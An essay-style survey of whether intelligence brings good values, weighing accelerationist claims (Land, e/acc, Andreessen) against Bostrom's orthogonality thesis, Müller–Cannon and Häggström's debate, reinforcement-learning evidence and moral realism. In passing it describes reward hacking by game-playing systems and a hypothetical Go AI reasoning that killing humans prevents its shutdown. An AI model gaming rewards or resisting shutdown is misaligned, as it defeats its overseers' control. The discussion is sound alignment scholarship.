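# Does greater intelligence lead to good values? An assumption behind the case for accelerating AI

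## The assumption and the people who make it

Accelerationism is the view that people should speed up technological and market development, which today means above all the development of artificial intelligence (AI). Its supporters disagree about why. Some expect it to make people richer and healthier, while others value the growth of intelligence for its own sake, whether or not humans share in it. The British philosopher Nick Land, who supplied some of the vocabulary, does not promise that humanity will benefit.

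Many of the hopeful versions of the case for accelerating AI assume, usually without argument, that agents' goals tend to become good as intelligence or market competition grows. This is the convergence assumption. If it is true, there is less reason to worry about the goals of a very capable AI system, since greater capability also improves them. Otherwise, the case for building such systems quickly has to rest on other grounds.

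### From Land to effective accelerationism

Land, in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism*, finds the idea in Karl Marx, who said in an 1848 speech that he favoured free trade because it would hasten the social revolution. The French philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari took up the idea in *Anti-Oedipus* (1972). They asked whether the revolutionary path might lead further into the market instead of out of it, and recommended that one "accelerate the process". By 1994 Land was a young philosopher with a following. Kritik Bakış's *Silicon Valley’s Favorite Doomsaying Philosopher* (2026) opens with "Meltdown", a talk Land gave that spring to academics, hackers and DJs in the English Midlands. Benjamin Noys, a critic of the idea, later named it "accelerationism". In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to claim acceleration for the anti-capitalist left by separating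 technology from capital, a separation Land dismisses as wholly artificial.

Land describes modern capitalism as an accelerating feedback loop. Commerce and industry stimulate each other, so each increase leads to another. A thermostat uses negative feedback to correct departures from a set temperature, but nothing outside the capitalist loop gives it a target. Land therefore calls the process "inherently nihilistic" and writes that mankind is "its temporary host, not its master".

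The Silicon Valley movement that borrowed the word is younger and mostly more cheerful. A Twitter user under the name Beff Jezos announced "effective accelerationism", or e/acc, in May 2022, as The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back* recounts. Behind the name was Guillaume Verdon, a theoretical physicist who led work on quantum deep learning at Google X and then founded a computing start-up, Extropic. The investor Joe Lonsdale, in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, presents e/acc as Verdon's answer to people who spread distrust of technology. A theory followed on 10 July 2022, when Jezos and bayeslord (2022), in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, tried to ground the case for acceleration in thermodynamics and evolution. (The second author is also pseudonymous.)

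The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) brought related ideas to a wider public in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*. He lists Jezos, bayeslord and Land among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism, and he takes from Land the phrase "techno-capital machine" for the combination of technology and markets. On 1 January 2026 his firm, Andreessen Horowitz, re-posted *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz* (2023), a conversation in which its two founders take questions about the manifesto. Dell, Boyle and colleagues (2025) also spent part of a podcast, *Monitoring the Situation #3*, discussing who Land is. These are signs of the firm's continuing interest in the manifesto and in Land, but they are weak evidence about what anyone there now believes about the values of intelligent machines.

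### The argument in premises

Put in its simplest form, the argument runs:

1. Acceleration brings greater intelligence into the world sooner.
2. Greater intelligence brings better ends.
3. So acceleration brings a better future.

Critics of accelerationism mostly accept the first premise and dispute the second. Fewer restrictions and more investment probably bring capable systems earlier, and much of the alarm about AI depends on this belief.

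The conclusion also does not follow directly from the second premise. Better goals make a better future only if the agents who hold them have the power to carry them out, and only if nothing irreversible happens first. Even if minds do become good once they are intelligent enough, a system that can do great damage but is not yet intelligent enough to be good could ruin the outcome, and developing AI faster would not prevent that.

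"Ends" in the second premise has to mean final goals. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it helps to reach another goal. Pollack's blog post about Land, *Of Machines and Monkeys*, gives the example of someone who has to learn to read in order to read *Hamlet*. Learning to read is the instrumental goal, and reading the play is the final goal, or at least closer to one. Greater intelligence plainly helps an agent choose its instrumental goals well, because finding good ways to reach a goal is a large part of what people mean by intelligence. The claim that greater intelligence also improves an agent's final goals is a further one, and much less obvious.

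The best-known denial that greater intelligence guarantees better values is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. Many people on the opposite side appeal to moral realism, the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone thinks or wants.

### Who holds the second premise

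Andreessen comes closest to stating the assumption outright. He writes that "Intelligence makes everything better," and adds that smart people and smart societies outperform less smart ones on virtually every metric. Taken literally, "everything" includes people's goals as well as their ability to achieve them. His support for the claim is narrower, because outperforming others on a metric only means being better at achieving what it measures, which may not be worth achieving.

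Elsewhere in the manifesto, machines have no goals of their own that could improve. They "work for us", and humans remain the masters of technology. On this reading, Andreessen is talking about more powerful tools in the hands of people whose aims are already decent enough, and his optimism does not need the second premise. He also says he holds what the economist Thomas Sowell calls the constrained vision, which takes people as they are. He quotes Adam Smith on the butcher and the baker, who feed their customers out of self-interest, and concludes that markets do not require people to be well intentioned. This is a reason to think that bad motives do less harm under a market than one might fear, but not that markets improve those motives.

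Andreessen returns to improvement in one short passage, where he compares the contest between ideas to natural selection and credits technology and markets with making that contest benefit people. He says the "best and most productive" ideas win. But a productive idea can be a bad one, such as a more addictive cigarette that sells well, and he does not explain why the most productive ideas should also be the best.

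In *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, Jezos and bayeslord imply something close to the claim that smarter beings become more moral, though they never state it. Their argument relies on selection, the process by which the types that survive, grow or copy themselves fastest become the most common. They argue that nature will statistically favour higher forms of intelligence because these are better at finding and using resources, and that e/acc means having faith in this process and following the "will of the universe". The plainest example is their reply to the fear of "zombie" intelligence, meaning capable minds without consciousness. They write that zombies are no cause for worry because they will be at a thermodynamic and evolutionary disadvantage against conscious minds. Competition would then rule out one kind of worthless future without anyone having to aim for a better one. They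 offer little support for this beyond positing that consciousness appears once intelligence passes a certain threshold of scale.

They offer human beings less. They write that the movement has no particular allegiance to biology as the material of intelligence, and that some members, including Jezos, consider themselves post-humanists who expect intelligence to move to other materials in order to reach the stars. Other supporters have more ordinary aims. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, replied to a critic that e/acc supporters care deeply about creating as much "human abundance" as possible. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), a blog post from the older accelerationist scene, treats the reply as a candid admission that e/acc is centrist. Tan and Jezos could both accept the second premise but mean different things by "better".

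Land agrees that greater intelligence leads to particular values, but he does not count kindness to humans among them. In "Against Orthogonality", a post whose main passages Pollack quotes, he starts from the drives that the AI researcher Steve Omohundro expected in almost any advanced system: self-preservation, efficiency, the acquisition of resources, and creativity. Most writers treat these drives as means to other goals. Land holds a strong form of convergence, in which they "exhaust the domain of real purposes" and an intelligent being has nothing else to want in the end. Pollack, who declares himself "with the monkeys", reads Land as preferring a future of maximal intelligence even if human priorities are abandoned.

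Recent reporting on Land supports this reading. According to Kritik Bakış, Land believes that superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, will kill us all, while followers in San Francisco ask how to bring it about faster. That is a journalist's wording, but it is consistent with Land's own line about a temporary host. Mind Matters (2026) quotes the writer Vincent Lê, who says Land's ideas "radically diverge" from the accelerationism now in fashion. Elon Musk has warned that AI might destroy humanity and also thinks that we probably live in a simulation. When The Spectator asked Land about Musk in 2025, Land called holding both beliefs "an extraordinary contradiction". An accelerationist who argues that AI will treat people well cannot cite Land in support.

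### Four claims and three strengths

The three texts disagree partly because "intelligence leads to good values" can mean several things. It is worth writing them out:

- The final goals of intelligent agents become alike.
- The goals that they come to share are morally good.
- Those goals are good for human beings.
- The agents act on them.

Land's position shows that the goals could become alike without being good for any human. An outcome could also be morally good and still be bad for humans. Suppose that the correct morality is to bring about as much happiness as possible, and that artificial minds need far fewer resources than people to be happy. An agent that replaced humanity with a larger and happier population of these minds would then be doing right, even though the result would be a catastrophe for us. Jezos and bayeslord profess no allegiance to biology, so their position leaves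 room for this outcome. Tan, who wants abundance for humans, would presumably call it a failure.

Acting on a moral belief is also separate from holding it. Many people believe they should give more to famine relief but do not. An AI system might likewise work out what morality requires, describe it accurately when asked, and still do something else.

A good future does not require likeness, the claim that gets most of the attention. One agent might devote itself to medicine and another to music, with no final goal in common, and both could be excellent to live alongside. The hopeful accelerationist needs to show that intelligent agents will have goals that are good for human beings and will act on them. Showing that all intelligent agents will want the same things does not establish either point.

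Each claim also comes in different strengths. One version is that intelligence *necessarily* leads to good ends, so that no sufficiently intelligent agent could lack them, whatever its design. A single possible counterexample would refute this version, which the orthogonality thesis contradicts most directly. Land uses similarly absolute language when he asserts that nature has never produced a final value except by the overgrowth of an instrumental one.

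A more cautious person may say that intelligence *usually* has this effect, at least in the kinds of mind that people are likely to build. Andreessen's "virtually every metric" is a claim of this kind. One clever villain does not refute it, and testing it requires evidence about how often intelligence and good ends go together. "Usually" may be good enough if thousands of separate systems each do a little of the world's work, since the rest can contain an occasional bad one, but the exceptions matter a great deal if one system becomes powerful enough to determine the future by itself.

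Or good ends may come *only under competition*. Jezos and bayeslord need to assume only this, because their argument is about what happens to a population of competitors and can leave open what any single mind will come to want. The claim then depends on the competition lasting, since a winner with no rivals is under no further pressure. It also depends on what the competition rewards, because selection will produce deceivers if deceit helps competitors succeed.

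### Five routes from intelligence to good ends

The second premise is broad enough that it needs some process to support it, and there are five main candidates. The first and oldest is moral knowledge. If moral realism is true, a smarter mind might discover moral facts much as it discovers facts about chemistry, and then live by them. The second is reflection, which could work even without moral facts, since an agent that examines its own goals may find some of them confused or petty and give them up. The third is the set of instrumental drives that Land emphasizes. Survival and resources are useful for nearly every goal, and agents might eventually pursue them as goals in themselves. The fourth is cooperation. Agents that deal with one another repeatedly may learn that honesty and fairness benefit them, and may come to value both for their own sake. The fifth is selection by markets or physics,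 which Jezos and bayeslord rely on and Andreessen sometimes does. Selection doesn't require any individual mind to improve, because agents with the wrong goals lose out to the others.

These routes do not all lead to the same values. Moral knowledge would point an agent towards what is right, which might not favour humans. Cooperation favours those with something to offer, and it is unclear how much humans could offer a far more capable machine.

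## What the orthogonality thesis claims

Nick Bostrom gave the orthogonality thesis its name and its usual wording. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) describes intelligence and final goals as "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary", and Bostrom kept that definition in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Orthogonal axes are at right angles, like the two axes of a graph, so a point can move along one without moving along the other. In Bostrom's view, almost every combination of intelligence and final goal is possible. A brilliant agent could have the sole final goal of counting the grains of sand on Boracay, and another could want only to make as many paperclips as possible.

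The thesis depends on a narrow meaning of "intelligence". Bostrom means skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends, and he leaves out good judgement about what is worth wanting. He borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who imagined a man who cares about future pain in the ordinary way unless it will fall on a Tuesday. The man would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but says that such a man could still be an excellent planner, who might, for example, book all his dental work for Tuesdays.

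The idea goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. In a line that Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis* quotes, he said that a man who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched is not going against reason. If Hume was right, learning more facts could never by itself give an agent a new final goal. Bostrom's argument does not depend on Hume's view, because even if some beliefs do motivate, an agent could have a desire strong enough to override them, or could be highly intelligent without acquiring those beliefs.

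Bostrom writes "more or less" because there are exceptions. A very simple system may not have the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent agent that strongly wants to be unintelligent will probably not stay intelligent for long. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, a later paper from Bostrom's institute at Oxford, Stuart Armstrong concedes that the thesis "taken literally, is false". He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complex that they would cripple any agent that held them, such as one that takes five planets' worth of material to write down. He argues that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any of the remaining goals.

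### Weak and strong forms

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who edited the Arbital entry with others, separates two versions of the thesis. Weak orthogonality is the claim that, for almost any goal an agent could work out how to pursue, a highly intelligent agent that pursues it is possible. Strong orthogonality adds that such an agent need not be twisted, inefficient or especially complicated. For example, under the strong version, wanting to make paperclips for their own sake adds no difficulty beyond that of making them.

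The difference between the weak and strong forms matters when agents compete. Suppose an agent devoted to paperclips could exist only with a blind spot that kept it from noticing how pointless paperclips are, and that this blind spot made it worse at science. The weak form would still be true, but the strong form would be false, and agents with better goals would have an advantage over it.

Both versions are about which designs are possible. Arbital describes the thesis as descriptive, not normative. Neither version implies that paperclips are as valuable as people, or that there are no moral facts.

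### From possible to likely

Many people understand the thesis in a third way, as a statistical claim. "Orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated" in statistics, so they take the thesis to mean that intelligence and good goals are uncorrelated in the systems people will actually build. If that were true, you couldn't use a system's intelligence to predict whether its goals are good.

This could be false even if the weak form is true. Suppose that companies build a thousand very intelligent systems and 990 of them have good goals, while only 500 of a thousand less intelligent systems do. The ten very intelligent systems with bad goals show that high intelligence and bad goals can go together. But intelligence and good goals are still strongly correlated in this example, so the next very intelligent system would probably have good goals.

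Writers easily slip from one reading to the other. Armstrong opens his paper with famous scientists, from the humanitarian Darwin to the vindictive Newton and the war criminal Shirō Ishii, and takes them as a hint that high intelligence does not much affect people's ethics. That is a claim about correlation, and a hand-picked list can show only that such combinations of intelligence and character occur. He later narrows his thesis to what can exist, then offers a weaker one for the systems people could build, under which high intelligence puts "extremely little constraint" on an agent's final goals. This could mean that few combinations of intelligence and goals are impossible, which he argues for, or that all of them are about equally likely, which he gives no reason to believe. The resilience researcher David Denkenberger and three co-authors go further in a paper comparing emergency food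 with AI safety. They call the goals of such an AI "essentially arbitrary" and cite Bostrom, who argued only about what is possible.

A commenter on the Arbital entry suspects that people defend a form of the thesis that is true but useless, then rely on a useful but implausible one without noticing the switch.

Critics can also confuse one version of the thesis with another. The post *the orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* begins with a remark by the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who says that anyone who accepts the "practical version" of the thesis cannot regard education and knowledge as ways of making people morally better. This is a fair challenge to the statistical reading, at least if that reading covers humans as well as machines. It does not count against the weak form, because even if schooling improved nearly everyone who received it, a mind that learned everything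 in the library and still wanted paperclips could be possible.

### The argument from a planner

The simplest argument for the thesis is that the space of possible minds is enormous, so it must contain minds with almost any goal. Arbital acknowledges that this proves little by itself, because the same reasoning implies that some possible minds believe 2 + 2 = 5, and such minds might be too confused to achieve anything. A better argument is to describe how to build an intelligent agent with almost any goal.

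It starts from a story about aliens who offer a million dollars for every paperclip that humans make. People would have no special trouble earning the money. They would ask how many paperclips each plan would produce and then look for the plan that produces the most. These are questions of fact, and a machine can answer them too. Nobody has to pay the machine if its design already makes it carry out whichever plan comes out on top. The general recipe has four steps:

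1. List the available actions.
2. For each action *a*, predict the possible outcomes *o* and how probable each one is, P(*o* | *a*).
3. Give each outcome a score, U(*o*), using a goal function.
4. Multiply each score by its probability, add up the results for each action, and choose the action with the highest total, Σ P(*o* | *a*) U(*o*).

The goal function first appears in the third step, so a designer could replace it without changing the predictions made in the second step.

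Imagine two planners that run the same paperclip factory and differ only in their goal functions. The first scores an outcome by the number of paperclips made. The second scores it by how few people in the nearby town fall ill from the fumes. They can run the factory with its filters off or on, and they make identical predictions:

| Action | Predicted outcomes | Expected paperclips | Expected illnesses |
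|---|---|---|---|
| Filters off | 90%: 10 million paperclips, 200 people ill. 10%: a breakdown, 2 million paperclips, nobody ill | 9.2 million | 180 |
| Filters on | 6 million paperclips, 5 people ill | 6 million | 5 |

The first planner turns the filters off and the second turns them on, though they agree on every fact. If asked how many people would fall ill, the first planner could correctly answer 180 and would still leave the filters off.

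If both planners become more intelligent and discover that the true chance of a breakdown with the filters off is 60%, the expected output without filters falls to 5.2 million paperclips (0.4 × 10 million + 0.6 × 2 million). That is less than 6 million, so the first planner turns the filters on too. Its goal function has not changed, although an observer in the town might see the decision as moral progress. If the planner later finds a way to prevent breakdowns, it will turn the filters off again.

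### Can prediction and goals come apart?

The example assumes that prediction and goals are separate parts, so a designer can swap one and keep the other. Armstrong says the thesis would be trivially true for an AI with a built-in utility function, which is a goal function like those above. He adds that many real designs are not like this, including neural networks, the kind of program behind today's leading AI systems. Nobody can find a line of code in such a network that holds its goal. Human brains do not obviously divide into prediction and goals either. The researcher Jessica Taylor rejects strong orthogonality partly because she doubts that minds split cleanly into beliefs and values.

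Limited computing power raises a further difficulty. No real planner can predict everything, so it has to choose which questions to think about, and that choice already depends on what it wants. Arbital answers that agents with very different goals would choose many of the same questions. A paperclip maker with no curiosity still has good reason to learn physics, because physics will help it make paperclips.

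Armstrong tries to avoid the problem by joining two systems. Suppose people can build an "oracle", a superintelligent AI that only answers questions about the world, and does so accurately. They could attach it to a second AI that has only human ability and some goal G. The second AI would query the oracle about the result of each possible action, then choose the action that best achieves G. The combined system would be superintelligent and would pursue G, even if nobody could separate the beliefs from the values inside either part. Anyone who denies the thesis therefore has to say that such an oracle is impossible, or that its answers would stop being useful to anyone with the wrong goal.

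This is a strong argument for the weak form. It is weaker support for the strong form, because a pair of systems that has to pass questions back and forth might be slower than a single system whose goals suited its way of thinking. In the comments on the Arbital entry, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano similarly suggests that a system's behaviour may have to reflect its goals at many levels of organization, which would make a system with a complicated goal at least slightly less efficient. He expects the loss to be small. In his toy model, two projects race for control of the world, and their productivity varies widely by chance. A project with a 5% handicap still has about a 48% chance of being the more productive.

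The failure of the orthogonality thesis would not by itself be good news for accelerationists. Christiano thinks that if some goals turn out to be harder for a powerful system to hold, human values are much more likely to be among them than the goal of making paperclips. Systems that simply want to spread their own influence might have the advantage.

### Two senses of "intelligence"

The thesis is best known as a premise in the argument that AI could wipe out humanity. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, set that argument out in two premises:

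1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and it would be out of human control.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.

The argument concludes that superintelligent AI is an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction. Müller and Cannon think both premises are true when read charitably, but only because "intelligence" means something different in each. The first premise is about general intelligence, the broad ability that humans have, at a much higher level. The second is about instrumental intelligence, the ability to find good ways to reach a given goal. If they are right, the conclusion does not follow from the two premises.

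Their argument relies on what they call frames. A chess program works inside the frame of the game and has no information about the world outside it, so it is no threat, however well it plays. To become dangerous, it would have to step outside the game and realize, for example, that it could win more often if it controlled the electricity supply. Humans step outside frames all the time. An adult playing chess with a small child may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win. Müller and Cannon ask why a machine that could step outside the game to find new ways of winning should be unable to reconsider whether winning is the point.

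Müller and Cannon illustrate this with an imaginary successor to the Go-playing program AlphaGo. People who fear AI suppose that the machine could think "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" and "I should kill all humans because that would improve my chances of winning", but apparently suppose that it could not think "Some things are more important than me winning at Go". Müller and Cannon find this distinction arbitrary.

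The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. This means being good at achieving goals, and a machine that is extremely good at achieving bad goals in the real world is dangerous. Instrumental intelligence includes the ability to move between frames. A Go machine that takes the electricity supply into account has widened its view a great deal, but it has done so to win at Go.

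On the forbidden thoughts, Häggström distinguishes the ability to consider a statement from the ability to conclude that it is true. A superintelligent machine could certainly consider whether killing everyone would be bad, but its conclusion would depend on what "bad" means to it. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", then killing everyone is bad only if it leads to fewer wins. A very intelligent machine would be especially unlikely to get this wrong, just as it would be especially unlikely to conclude that the moon is made of green cheese.

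Müller and Cannon can answer that people do sometimes reconsider what they want from life, and seem to use their intelligence when they do. Häggström agrees that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goals, but he expects it to change them only rarely, since it would judge any proposed change by the goals it already had. He grants that his reply would fail if there are moral facts that every sufficiently intelligent agent would discover and obey, though he doubts that there are.

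Häggström is right on the narrower point that the two premises can use "intelligence" in the same sense, and that the argument is then valid. The dispute is then over whether a mind that capable would in fact keep a bad goal, which a definition of intelligence cannot settle. Müller and Cannon still accept that a highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious damage if people designed or used it badly.

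### The evidence from training

The planner is an idealized design, and engineers do not usually build AI systems this way. In *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, Dung looks instead at reinforcement learning, in which a system tries different actions and training strengthens the behavior that earns a reward. The designers choose a reward function, a rule that turns results into a number, such as the score in a video game. Training then makes the system better at raising that number.

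Dung points out that designers choose an AI system's reward function separately from the skill the system acquires. They can use much the same method to train a system to excel at more or less any reward function, as long as the rewards are frequent enough for it to learn from. Even a large model capable of very sophisticated processing can learn to pursue something as simple as a game score. If the reward function determines the system's final goal, modern AI research already works much as we would expect from the orthogonality thesis.

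The clearest cases are those in which designers chose the reward badly. Game-playing systems often find a trick that earns rewards without playing the game as intended, such as moving in circles forever. They may be superhuman at collecting the reward, but that skill does not lead them to do something more worthwhile.

The argument has a gap at the condition "if the reward function determines the system's final goal". Dung uses a modest notion of a goal, on which having one largely means showing a certain pattern of behaviour. But training could produce a system that behaves well by the reward function while pursuing something else that happened to coincide with it. If the coin in a game always lay at the right-hand end of the level, a system rewarded for reaching the coin might learn to go right instead. Choosing a reward is therefore not quite the same as choosing a goal, but this does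 not support the convergence assumption, since going right is not a morally better goal than getting the coin.

A game-playing system needs a fairly narrow set of skills, while a superintelligence would have to solve a wide range of complicated real-world problems. Dung leaves open whether designers can train such general abilities only with certain kinds of reward. For instance, a system might learn to understand people only if its training rewards helping them. If so, general intelligence would limit which goals a system could have, and the thesis would be weaker for the most capable systems than for game players. Dung also notes that it is harder to say what a system's final goal would be if it learned in some way other than reinforcement learning. Commercial language models, the programs behind chatbots, go through reinforcement learning only after they have learned from large amounts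 of text.

### Possible goals and probable ones

None of these arguments shows that bad goals are likely. The planner in the factory can be given the goal of helping the townspeople as easily as the goal of making paperclips, so the argument that a dangerous superintelligence is possible also shows that a benevolent one is possible. The two need not be equally likely. Which one people get depends on what they try to build and how well their methods work.

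Developers will mostly try to produce good goals, or at least goals that suit their customers, as Armstrong recognizes. He expects the first advanced systems to come from particular teams using particular methods and aiming at a small part of the space of goals. For them, he says, the thesis is mainly a warning not to count on intelligence alone. The thesis is enough to refute the view that a sufficiently intelligent machine *must* be good, but an accelerationist who thinks such machines will *usually* be good can accept everything Bostrom says about what is possible.

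The thesis also doesn't show that good goals are hard to train. Bostrom says in a footnote that even if almost every combination of intelligence and goals is logically possible, it may not be easy in practice to give a superintelligent agent a particular goal, including one that respects human beings. It may not be especially difficult either. Dung also leaves this question open. He concludes that the danger is significant if superintelligence is likely to arrive and harmless goals are very difficult to instil, and he calls both assumptions strong.

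## Would a smarter mind discover moral truth and act on it?

The oldest argument that intelligence leads to good values is that a smarter mind would learn what is right and act on it. If a superintelligent machine did this, it would correct its own bad goals, and it would matter much less which goals developers manage to train.

### The argument from moral facts

A careful version of this argument comes from someone who does not endorse it. Häggström (2018), in *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, looked for weaknesses in the standard account of what advanced AI would want. He examined moral realism as one of four challenges and judged the criticisms "far from conclusive". As Dung presents it, the argument combines three views:

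1. There are moral truths, as moral realists believe.
2. These truths are knowable, so a superintelligence would know them (the denial of moral scepticism).
3. Anyone who sincerely judges that they ought to do something is necessarily motivated to do it (moral internalism).

It follows that a superintelligence would have some motivation to do what is right. To conclude that it would do what is right, we must also assume that this motivation outweighs everything else it wants.

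The paperclip planner from the factory example shows why this matters. It expected 9.2 million paperclips and 180 illnesses with the filters off, against 6 million and 5 with them on. Suppose it now judges that making people ill is wrong, and this judgement moves it enough to treat each illness as a loss of *w* paperclips. It will turn the filters on only if

6,000,000 − 5*w* > 9,200,000 − 180*w*,

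which requires *w* to be more than about 18,300. A planner that would give up 10,000 paperclips to spare one person an illness has a real moral motivation, but it still leaves the filters off.

None of the three views specifies how large *w* is. Even if an agent ought to put moral reasons above all others, as some philosophers think, it can be only weakly motivated to do so. Sekatskaya (2026), in *Against Coercion*, compares moral laws with physical laws, which nobody can break, and says that recognizing an obligation is fundamentally different from having no choice but to fulfil it.

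Moral motivation might also stop an agent from acting at all. Corabi (2017) argues in *Superintelligence as Moral Philosopher* that a superintelligence could realistically adopt several conflicting goals and be unable to act on any of them. Such a machine would be less dangerous than one that single-mindedly made paperclips, but it would not cure diseases or create wealth.

### The realist case against orthogonality

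The philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog thinks that moral knowledge would change what a superintelligence wants. He starts from Derek Parfit's example of a man who does not care about pain on future Tuesdays. The man knows what day it is and how much the pain will hurt, so he makes no factual mistake, but he still seems irrational. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that goals can be irrational, as well as plans. A fully rational man would see that the day of the week makes no difference to how bad a pain is. Likewise, he argues, a machine far more intelligent than any human should see that pleasure is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

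Bentham's Bulldog thinks it unlikely that a machine able to take over the world would reason well about means but not about ends. Such a machine would need to reason well in general and learn many things that nobody can observe directly, such as calculus and the fact that no bachelor can be married. If it can work out truths of mathematics and logic, he sees no reason why it could not work out moral truths too. He cites humans as a precedent. Evolution shaped people to reproduce, but it also gave them a general ability to reason, which they have used to overcome some of their instincts, including moral reactions that rest on disgust.

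He also thinks that imagining a superintelligent paperclip maker proves little. We can just as easily imagine a genius who reasons perfectly about everything except evolution, which she denies. Yet we still expect a superintelligence to accept evolution, because it could follow the evidence.

Bentham's Bulldog considers the objection that a machine without feelings could never learn why pain is bad. He replies that a mind intelligent enough to destroy the world might have to be conscious, or might work out the value of experience without having any. It might also try to become conscious, just as people would want to try a new experience if many aliens told them it was good. He answers the worry that such a machine would care only about its own pleasure with Parfit's argument that the distinction between oneself and others is arbitrary. He gives moral realism about an 85% chance of being true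 and the orthogonality thesis about 50%, and he still thinks there is about an 8% chance that AI will end humanity.

If there are moral facts, the comparison with mathematics is a good reason to expect a smarter mind to learn them. It is a weaker reason to expect that mind to be motivated by them. An AI whose only goal is to make paperclips might learn ethics as it would learn calculus, because it is useful. Knowing ethics would help it predict and persuade people.

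Only the Tuesday example is left to connect knowledge with motivation, and it relies on a concern the man already has. He cares about pain on the other six days, and on Tuesdays once they arrive, so reason only has to extend that concern to future Tuesdays. In a machine that has never cared about anyone's pleasure, reason would have no concern to start from.

### Do moral and general learning depend on each other?

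The philosopher Peter Railton gives a different reason to expect good values. In *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial* (2020), he suggests that there may be a "root connection" between learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant features of a situation, such as harm. If the two abilities are connected in this way, removing a system's ethics would also damage its general problem-solving, whereas developers could presumably remove ethics they had added to a finished system without making it less intelligent.

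Railton's main evidence comes from infants. People are the most important part of an infant's surroundings, so she has to learn to predict them. She does this better if she represents their goals and beliefs as different from her own. By nine months, infants can work out what someone is trying to do from their behavior. In their second year, they spontaneously try to help an adult finish a failed task, even if the adult is a stranger and offers no reward. Three- and four-year-olds in a range of cultures will resist a rule from an authority figure if they think it is unfair or does too much harm.

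Adults explicitly teach children only part of this. Railton thinks children use much the same understanding of other minds to learn about the world and to judge people morally. For example, a child who can tell an accident from a deliberate act can better predict what will happen next and decide whom to trust. She can also judge whether someone who hurt her meant to.

Railton finds similar connections in adults. Reviews of brain-imaging studies indicate that moral judgement relies heavily on a brain network that people also use to remember, imagine possible futures and infer what others are thinking. Psychopaths, often imagined as coldly rational, have serious deficits in attention and impulse control and are poor at foreseeing bad outcomes, including for themselves. Railton suggests that artificial systems might learn ethics as language systems learn grammar, by finding the structure in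 many examples without anyone programming in the rules.

This is a serious hypothesis, but the evidence is about creatures that begin life helpless and depend on others to learn. An AI system doesn't start out that way. Railton also acknowledges that people with "Machiavellian" personalities can be quite intelligent and do well for a long time by exploiting others. He replies that exploiting a community of knowledge is different from building one, and that no known human community is mostly Machiavellian. That may be true of people, but an AI system that works with many copies of itself may have less need to earn anyone's trust.

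Many of the abilities he describes are also useful to a con artist, who has to understand other people's goals and beliefs to deceive them. Toddlers who help strangers also seem to want them to succeed. But that desire may not come from learning to understand other minds, because evolution may have given it to infants separately.

Railton's hypothesis is about how minds are likely to develop, and he doesn't claim that every possible superintelligence would be moral. As Dung notes, the hypothesis is therefore, strictly speaking, compatible with the orthogonality thesis. If machines usually acquired moral concern as they learned about the world, a dangerous superintelligence would be possible but unlikely.

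### Knowing what is right without caring

Dung's main reply is that understanding morality is different from caring about it. Bostrom claims only that intelligence is independent of final goals, not of moral reasoning. A superintelligence could answer moral questions better than anyone else while wanting only paperclips. Its moral knowledge would then usually give it no reason to change its goal.

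Dung illustrates this with a football player who wants his team to win. If he stopped wanting that, he might join the other side, which would make his team less likely to win. So he has a reason to keep his goal, even if he learns that the other team deserves to win. People do sometimes revise their deepest goals, and whether a machine would do so depends more on reflection than on moral knowledge.

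Lu (2026) draws a similar distinction in *Meta-ethics and AI*. For an AI system to have an ethics of its own, Lu requires that it be able to derive moral principles, intend to act on them and be able to revise them when they conflict. A system could be very good at deriving principles without intending to follow them.

Internalism is the view that sincere moral judgement always motivates. It is supposed to rule out a mind that knows what is right but has no motivation to do it. The standard objection is the amoralist, a person who understands morality very well but is unmoved by it. An example would be a professor of moral philosophy who gives excellent ethical advice and never feels any inclination to follow it. Psychopaths may be real examples.

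Strong internalists, who hold that moral judgement always motivates, don't usually deny that there could be such a professor, but they do deny that she is making genuine moral judgements. When she says "I ought to keep my promise", she may only mean that other people call this an obligation, or she may lack the concept of "ought". Dung points out that the same applies to a superintelligence that says "killing is wrong" and then turns everyone into paperclips. Strong internalism allows that this could happen, and implies only that the machine was not making a sincere moral judgement.

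A realist could answer that a superintelligence would know every moral truth, and so must make genuine moral judgements, but this depends on what "know" means. If it means being able to answer any moral question correctly, a superintelligence would probably know whatever moral truths there are, but the professor shows that one can know them in this sense without being moved. If knowing a moral truth includes being moved by it, moral knowledge always motivates, but we can no longer assume that a highly intelligent machine would have any.

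Defining moral judgement so that it always motivates does not change what motivates a machine. Similarly, if we decided that nobody really knows smoking is deadly unless they want to quit, we would change whom we describe as knowing it, but we would not make any smoker want to quit.

Many internalists hold a weaker view, conditional internalism, which says that moral judgement necessarily motivates people who meet some condition, such as being psychologically normal or practically rational. A superintelligence would not have a normal human psychology. It might be practically rational, but intelligence alone would guarantee this only if practical rationality means being good at reaching one's goals. If practical rationality also requires caring about the right things, the accelerationist has to show that intelligence brings such care, which was the original question.

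### What metaethicists believe

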